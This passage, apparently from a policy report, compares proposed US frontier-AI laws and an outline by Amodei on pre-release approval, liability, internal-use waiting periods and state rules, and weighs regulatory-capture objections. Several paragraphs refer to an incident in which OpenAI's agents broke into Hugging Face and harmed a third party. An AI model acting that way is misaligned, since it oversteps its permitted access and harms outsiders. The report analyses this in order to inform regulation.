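|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block, without binding federal safety standards | Mainly testing |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval for advanced models | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Building and internal use |
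| | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | After harm has occurred |
| Amodei's outline | Power to block risky training; evaluators inside companies | Building |
| | A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Internal use |
| | Mandatory risk assessments and outside testing | Depends on when the law requires them |

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement most closely reflects the view that an unreleased system is safe. By itself, the requirement would not have stopped OpenAI from testing a research model that the company never meant to sell. It might also encourage a company to make more use of a model internally while waiting for approval.

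The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would apply more naturally to the Hugging Face incident, because the agents harmed a third party in a way OpenAI did not intend. If Congress wrote the rule as strict liability, Hugging Face could ask OpenAI to pay for the cleanup without proving that OpenAI was careless. But most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027.

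Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build its successor, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14-day trial. If a developer finished such a model every six months, it would still have about four months to use each one for research after a 60-day wait, or about three after a 90-day wait. The rule would slow the use of each model to build the next but would not stop it. It would also have to define "much stronger", or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

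### Regulatory capture and other objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, often by making compliance too expensive for competitors. The worry is reasonable, because a fixed cost burdens smaller companies more. A hypothetical compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 4% for one earning $500 million. A power to block training could also protect whichever company had already trained the best model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that government review could leave only a few approved models.

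But the measures in Amodei's outline would not all favour the leader. A wait before using a much stronger model most disadvantages the company that has one, and a rival could use the time to catch up. Whether the plan would entrench Anthropic depends on details such as who has to comply and whether the evaluators are independent of the large companies. Amodei's stake in the result is a good reason to check those details, but it doesn't show that the measures are unnecessary. Companies can also use their influence to weaken rules, as Bores alleges happened in New York. NYU Stern's Center reports that heavy influence from the industry preceded the removal of New York's audits, and that technology companies also fought the Illinois law, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

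Some critics object to state laws because developers have to follow several sets of rules. A company that discovers a critical safety incident in January 2027 will have 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but that agreement is forming around published safety frameworks. The conflict between the two states' rules is fairly small in practice, because their definitions are nearly identical and both let a developer comply through an equivalent federal reporting rule, if one ever exists.

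People who want to regulate only applications can object that even these laws burden research. The thresholds avoid much of this burden because few organisations can afford 10²⁶ operations. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But transparency is limited for unreleased models because the documents about them go mainly to officials.

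The AI Futures Project objects that governments may delay the wrong stage. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the measures that could widen the gap between internal and public models. SB 53 probably has only a small effect, because a developer must publish a report by the day of release but doesn't need permission, and frontier developers already publish system cards. The objection is stronger against a rule that requires approval before release and sets no condition on internal use.

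The same essay warns that liability could delay public release without affecting internal deployment, because internal deployment "doesn't cause direct harm". It was written a few weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Since the break-in, developers have had good reason to expect that a liability rule covering tests and internal use would cost them money before any release.
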